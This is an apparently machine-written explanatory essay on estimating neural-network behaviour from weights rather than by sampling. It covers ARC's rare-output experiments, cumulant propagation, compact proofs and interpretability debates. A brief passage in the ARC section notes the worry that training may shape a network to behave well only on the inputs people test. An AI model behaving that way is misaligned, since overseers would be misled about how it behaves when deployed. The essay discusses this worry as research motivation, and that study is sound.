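Suppose a ReLU has two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a bias of −1. Each input is an independent random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's total input, z, then also follows a bell curve, with mean μ = −1 and standard deviation σ = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Its average output is

E[max(0, z)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

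where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. This gives −0.1587 + 0.2420, or about 0.0833.

Someone who didn't know the formula could draw random inputs and average the outputs. A single output has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the average of N outputs has a typical error of 0.26/√N.

| Samples | Typical error | Error as a share of the answer |
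| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.026 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.0026 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00026 | 0.3% |

Each further digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples.

Sampling is much worse at estimating the probability of rare events. The chance that this unit's output exceeds 5 is Φ(−6), or about one in a billion. A million samples would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, as they would if the true probability were one in a billion billion. For an event of probability p, the relative error with N samples is about 1/√(Np), so estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% takes 10^11 samples. At one run per second, that is over 3,000 years.

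The formula is harder to apply to a second layer. Suppose a and b are the outputs of two ReLUs whose total inputs each follow the standard bell curve, and a third unit computes max(0, a − b). If a and b are independent, the third unit's average output is 0.28. Treating a − b as a bell curve gives 0.33, which is too high because ReLU outputs do not follow one. If the first two units have identical weights, a always equals b and the average is 0. An accurate method therefore has to account for how units vary together and how far their activity departs from a bell curve.

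### Unrelated until someone finds a reason

An estimator can't track every relationship among thousands of units, so it needs a default assumption about those it ignores. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, assumes that quantities are independent unless it finds a reason why they are related.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.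 The method therefore depends on finding any reason the conditions might be related.

ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that their estimates never rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 on/off inputs, a first analysis of its weights gives an estimated average output of 0, and 100 trial runs all output 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the runs cover only 100 of the roughly one million possible input combinations. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may give 1 once it has that explanation. ARC is this strict because training may have shaped a network to behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

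All this depends on surprising behaviour having an explanation. In February 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal version of this idea into a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits in a way that can be undone, and whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

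If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled them randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would do so. The chance that none would is less than 1 in 10^444, so if a circuit has no such input, there should be a reason.

The conjecture is that a fast program can check proposed explanations of circuits. The program must accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such input, and reject every explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. This is less demanding than requiring a proof, because the program may accept false explanations for a few circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical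 computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation could be impractical. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from the code except what it outputs for each input. If someone did this to a network, having every weight would be no more useful than being able to run it. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms. According to the same essay, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

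### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's early experiments on rare events ran the network, but far fewer times than ordinary sampling would need. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested one-, two- and four-layer transformers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens, each of which the model rated the most likely next token for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 texts. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

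Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For example, if one in ten of the new samples produces the token, and each of those inputs is sampled 100 million times more often than it occurs in the original text, the estimate is 0.1 × 10^−8, or one in a billion.

The other main method records the activity just before the model's output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to be the better of the two.

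In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models and criticised Wu and Hilton's scoring. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The score was undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real forecaster would not have those probabilities. The recombination method avoids zeros but overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens.

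Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the records of activity that come closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. If each stage keeps half of the records, thirty stages would reach a probability of about one in a billion. The method was less biased than recombination, but it sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal text, because the simple distribution it assumes for the activity did not fit. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it scored better than recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it leans towards overestimates, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer it even though it is less accurate.

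These experiments do not come close to estimating how often a chatbot causes harm, because they concern only a single next token and use text generated by simple random procedures rather than written by users.

### Networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output without sampling any inputs. They did this for networks with no loops, random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. By contrast, the theory of large random networks described earlier predicts averages that nearly all networks of a given type share.

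The method works through the layers in order, calculating summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the units' means, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. After each layer, it discards cumulants above a chosen order because there are too many to keep. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 17 million third-order ones, counting repeats.

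With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match the accuracy of the best versions of the method. With four hidden layers, it would need 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it kept fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed depth, the method is more efficient than sampling if the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers polynomial response functions, not the ReLUs used in these tests. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current program spends most of its running time on other steps.

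The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. It remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

ARC's methods for estimating behaviour from the weights break down as networks get deeper, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which invited outsiders to do better by any means, including sampling. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, made the networks wider and shallower in the second phase to give propagation a better chance.

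*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, reports that the advantage of third-order propagation fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. One reason is that errors in the estimated means accumulate from layer to layer. One team combined the two approaches by calculating the average activity of the sixth layer from the weights and using it to correct random samples, which made sampling about 2.4 times as efficient. The teams with the most accurate entries published nothing about their methods, so the survey may be missing the best technique.

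### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Training makes estimation harder because it creates relationships among the weights that the method for random networks isn't designed to handle. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes attempts to estimate the accuracy of very small networks trained to read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x_0 and x_1, so it only has to identify the smaller. Its answer depends on the sign of

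Δ = a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1

where the positive coefficients a_0 and a_1 take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, any error in the coefficients is in a harmless direction. In the other two, the network is right everywhere only if a_0 and a_1 are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs in a thin sliver covering 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate, and the calculation takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

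One network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and gives the right answer 98.5% of the time. Researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to shorten the calculation needed to estimate its behaviour, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

Researchers at ARC studied a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other units have too many strong connections to interpret this way, and the researchers could not turn their partial explanation into an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling, which means running the network on random lists.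 A sample of 10,000 lists would give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

### Guarantees from short proofs

Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without any sign of error, a proof gives a number that the network's true accuracy cannot fall below. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) examines how much computation such a proof needs. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes the longest, while proving only that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation.

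Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four to check and over 10^18 lists of ten. The transformers attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this by checking, for each possible largest number, how much attention the other numbers could draw away from it in the worst case. Such a proof covers many lists at once, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because most lists are not the worst case.

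The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the network works, and proofs based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was what they call structureless errors, the small parts of the weights that the explanation does not cover. A proof has to assume that these errors all push in the same harmful direction. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 could add up to 1, although independent errors with random signs would typically add up to only 0.1. ARC assumes independence by default, which would give the smaller figure. This explains why an estimate can be much closer to the true value than a guarantee from the same analysis.

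*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. This task has 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The proof took about a third as long as checking every input, a modest saving of time, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

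### Predictors that learn from other networks

Researchers can also train a second model to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, without explaining how the weights produce it. Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, did this with 120,000 small image classifiers. Using simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of its weights, they predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.98. Their predictors could also rank networks that had a different architecture, or were trained on a different set of images, from the networks used to train the predictors.

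Such statistics do not themselves make a network accurate. Shuffling the weights within each layer would normally reduce the network to guessing, but every mean, variance and percentile would be unchanged, so the predicted accuracy would stay the same. The predictor works on ordinary networks because training changes the weights in ways that correlate with accuracy among similarly trained networks, for instance by making them larger over time.

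A predictor that reads individual weights also has to handle their arbitrary order. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network does. A layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10^13 equivalent orderings. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Derek Lim and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a graph, so the order makes no difference. Their predictor, when trained on narrow networks, was less accurate on wider ones but still useful.

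This work requires large collections of trained networks, and *Model Zoos* (2022) supplies some so that researchers can study whether the networks' arrangement in the space of possible weights reveals their properties. Entrants in ARC's contest also trained models to correct their estimates. According to the contestant's survey, corrections built into the whole layer-by-layer calculation could work well, but those added at a single point usually failed on new networks, and one made the estimates slightly worse.

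A predicted accuracy also does not show which inputs a network will get wrong. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can misclassify completely different images.

None of these methods can yet replace running a current language model, which has billions of weights.

| Method | Networks on which it has worked | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propagating cumulants | Random weights, 256 units per layer, clear advantage up to about four hidden layers | Average output, probability of a rare event |
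| Explaining a trained network | 10 weights, and about as well as sampling at 32 | Accuracy |
| Rare-output estimation | Transformers with up to four layers | Rough probability of a single token, using thousands of runs |
| Compact proofs | Small transformers and networks with one hidden layer | Guaranteed minimum accuracy |
| Learned predictors | Mostly small image classifiers similar to those in the training collection | Likely accuracy |

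## Does predicting a network amount to understanding it?

Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights, without finding out how any of the classifiers told images apart. Someone with an exact copy of a network could even predict its behaviour perfectly without learning anything more about why it behaves that way.

People can also understand something they can't predict in detail. A very simple model of the Earth's climate balances the sunlight the planet absorbs against the heat it radiates:

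(1 − a) S / 4 = σT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), a is the share the planet reflects (about 0.3), σ is a physical constant, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. The solution is 255 degrees, or about −18°C. The real average is about 15°C, mostly because greenhouse gases trap heat. The equation can't forecast the weather on a particular day, but it explains why a darker planet would be warmer, and by how much. If a were 0.2, T would rise by about 9 degrees. Similarly, the theory of large random networks gives the typical size of the fluctuations but not the activity of any particular unit.

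Someone with an exact copy could answer "what if" questions too, by altering the copy and running it again, but each run answers only one question. The equation covers every value of a at once and shows which quantities matter. Colombo and Weinberger likewise argue that even a complete map of which parts of a brain affect which others might not explain a behaviour, because it might not be clear which of those effects matter for that behaviour.

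### A network as its own simplest description

The mathematician John von Neumann suggested in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, that some networks may have no explanation simpler than themselves. He started from McCulloch and Pitts's theorem that if people can describe a behaviour completely and unambiguously in words, some finite network of on/off units can produce it.

Von Neumann then asked how long such a description might be. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only shading to show their shape, and each addition makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape resembles another. He suggested that the only practical way to define that ability might be to give "a description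 of the connections of the visual brain", but he still believed that understanding the nervous system would require a new logical theory.

Mathematicians later made the idea of a simplest description precise by defining it, for a string of bits, as the shortest program that prints the string. A program of a few words can print a million 1s, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a description that much shorter. The table of a million coin tosses mentioned earlier almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A network that reproduced the table would need about a million bits of weights, because with far fewer it would be a much shorter description of the table.

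This property differs from computational irreducibility, which concerns how long a prediction takes. The coin-toss table has no short description, but looking up an entry is quick.

It is hard to show that a particular network has no simpler description. A failed search for one proves little, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. The behaviour may also have a much shorter description than the weights. For example, two networks with completely different weights can both add correctly, and "it adds" describes what both do.

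Training can make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new examples right. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time. For example, memorising the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 takes a table of 10,000 entries, while the rules of addition fit in a few lines.

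Visual resemblance may not have a short set of rules. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing Go well, and a player who has learned any small number of rules can still improve a lot by learning more. They expect human abilities to be more like Go, because much of what people know consists of facts that don't follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

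### A microprocessor with a complete wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which dates from the 1970s and powered early Apple and Atari machines. Another team had photographed the chip's circuits under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which are all of one type and behave without randomness. A simulation built from this wiring diagram could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so the connections and the rule for a transistor were enough to predict the chip's behaviour.

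Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether analysing the chip like a brain would produce the explanation that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game. Each transistor only helps with a simple operation, such as adding two bits, but a researcher who saw the same results in neurons might call some of them "Donkey Kong neurons". Suppose Donkey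 Kong were the only one of the three games to subtract while starting up. Every transistor used only for subtraction would then seem specific to Donkey Kong, even though any other game that subtracts would need it too.

Recordings were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that they worked independently, but assuming independence gave very poor predictions of the joint activity of 64 transistors. A network of three units shows how this can happen. Units A and B are each on half the time, at random, and C is on when exactly one of them is on. Any two units are independent, but the three are never all on at once, whereas three independent units would all be on an eighth of the time.

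Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity improves forecasts of the second's. The method correctly identified the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method, which summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six signals, detected the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

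Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that some neuroscientists thought the study attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are more variable than chips and have backup circuits. They also store what they learn in their connections, whereas a chip runs programs that are separate from its hardware.

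Jonas and Kording accept that the chip and a brain differ in many ways, but argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. Backup circuits, for instance, make it harder to learn anything by disabling one part. Sejnowski's point about programs is stronger, because a general-purpose chip uses the same transistors for many tasks, while the worm's touch cells have a specialised job, and killing them did help to explain how the worm responds to touch.

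The experiments on the chip were also cruder than they needed to be, because the chip performs many kinds of operation as a game starts. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They could also have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them. An engineer reading a circuit diagram has this kind of knowledge. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) recounts biologist Yuri Lazebnik's comparison of two ways to study a radio. The engineer traces the parts and draws the circuit, while the biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and listens for a change. The diagram is enough for the engineer, who already knows what the parts do and how radios work.

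### Better ways to remove parts

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) followed up the chip study with a small network that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other single connection or any single unit.

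To take combinations into account, they calculated each unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one by one, in some order, and noting how much the score changes when unit i joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φ_i = average of [score(earlier units and i) − score(earlier units)]

Suppose either of two units can produce a response worth one point, so removing just one doesn't lower the score. A Shapley value averages what a unit adds over every order in which the units could join. Whichever of the two joins first adds one point and the other adds nothing, so each gets half a point. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders and ranked neuron 0 as the most important unit. This ranking is fairer than one based on single removals, but it doesn't show what neuron 0 does.

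Removals can reveal more if researchers design them to decide between hypotheses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a planning area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, this activity soon recovered there, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A list of essential neurons would not explain how the halves work together in this way.

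### Understanding the training instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording think that people best understand a trained neural network through its architecture, its objective (the score that training tries to improve) and its learning rule. Their reason is that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. They conjecture that brains, too, are easier to understand through development and learning than through the connections that result.

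Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, similar to how temperature and pressure summarise the motion of atoms in a gas. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this can work for complex abilities, because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while every neuron may be different and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. However, some networks do have a compact description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, which researchers can identify from spontaneous activity alone.

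Knowing how a network learned is not the same as knowing what it learned, a distinction that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also draw. A very small example shows how much the training can predict about particular failures. Suppose a network computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and should learn to add its two inputs, but in every training example both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 satisfy the objective. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the inputs are equal. The difference between the weights, d = w₁ − w₂, therefore never changes, and training ends with w₁ = 1 + d/2 and w₂ = 1 − d/2. For new inputs, the network's error is

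d(x₁ − x₂)/2

Someone who knows the training can thus predict that the network will be wrong when its inputs differ, and can explain why. But the size and direction of the error depend on d, which comes from the random starting weights. In a large network there is usually no such formula, so using the starting weights means repeating the training. This produces a copy of the trained network, which can be used to predict the network's failures but doesn't explain them.

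Experiments on larger networks support the same conclusion. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both forecast behaviour on new kinds of input from what they found inside trained networks, rather than from how the networks had learned. Lillicrap and Kording's kind of understanding is more useful for their own main purpose, knowing how to change a system or build a new one.

### Many explanations of one small network

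Looking inside a trained network can also leave more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is on. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is on but not both, or it can check for "only A" and "only B" separately and switch on if either is true.

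| A | B | At least one on | Not both on | Only A on | Only B on | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each did the task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logical steps, and found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

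A single unit can fit several interpretations. Suppose a unit has two inputs, and its activity equals the number of inputs that are on. If the researcher counts any activity of 1 or more as "true", the unit detects that at least one input is on. If only 2 counts as "true", it detects that both are on.

In their second, stricter method, they started with the two algorithms in the table and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm, so two incompatible accounts of how the network works both passed a causal test.

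As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell as networks were trained on more logical functions at once, up to about four. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say how many explanations would fit one. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

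Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the small network's output, because all of them give the correct output for every combination of inputs.

That reasoning doesn't carry over to a language model, where nobody can test every input. Explanations that agree on all tested inputs can disagree on others, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. The choice of explanation also matters to someone who wants to edit the network, since two explanations that place the same step in different units suggest different edits. One remedy is to rely only on what the competing explanations share. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers repeatedly learn features from a model's activity,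 individual features can differ between attempts, but together the features cover much the same directions of activity.

### How much explanation does AI safety need?

Circuit tracing and parameter decomposition belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field has the wrong goal. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with only about a paragraph at a time, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to grasp would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If one existed, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. Shortening an explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

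Hendrycks and Hiscott also think mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In one project at Google DeepMind, researchers took months to find the parts of a large model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for extracting features from a model's activity, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, as meteorologists do in studying weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them.

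The argument from size is convincing against a complete explanation that fits in one person's head. But engineers can understand the 6502 without keeping all 3,510 transistors in mind, because they can study one module at a time. It is unclear whether large language models divide into modules as neatly. A short explanation can also cover unusual cases, as Gao and colleagues' bracket rule did for a very simple task. The failure of sparse autoencoders at one task is evidence against that method more than against the whole field, and the article predates Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a language model.

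Defenders of the field disagree about what it can deliver. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also sees uses for explanations where accurate predictions aren't enough, since some decisions legally require an explanation, and models that predict patterns in DNA and proteins often don't help biologists understand those patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They also argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. But as the small network shows, thousands of explanations may fit equally well.

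*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) defends the field but accepts the criticism that many studies find the parts that affect a behaviour and treat that as an explanation. In one case, researchers located layers of a language model that carry facts, but this did not show that changing those layers was an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues recommend proposing the steps of a computation and then looking for parts that could carry them out. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, for example, but understood those areas better once they had a theory of the steps involved.

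Other researchers want only enough insight for a particular task. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic" and distinguish it from an "ambitious" one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with crucial failures that tests of behaviour miss. Success is easy to measure with the pragmatic approach, since a tool only has to do its job better than the alternatives. DeepMind compared its sparse autoencoders with alternatives in this way and found that they fell short.

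However, a pattern that helps predict a network's behaviour may mislead someone trying to change it. Some of the attention patterns that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used for forecasting suppressed the rule they predicted, so an engineer who disabled such a pattern to remove the rule could have made the network follow it more.
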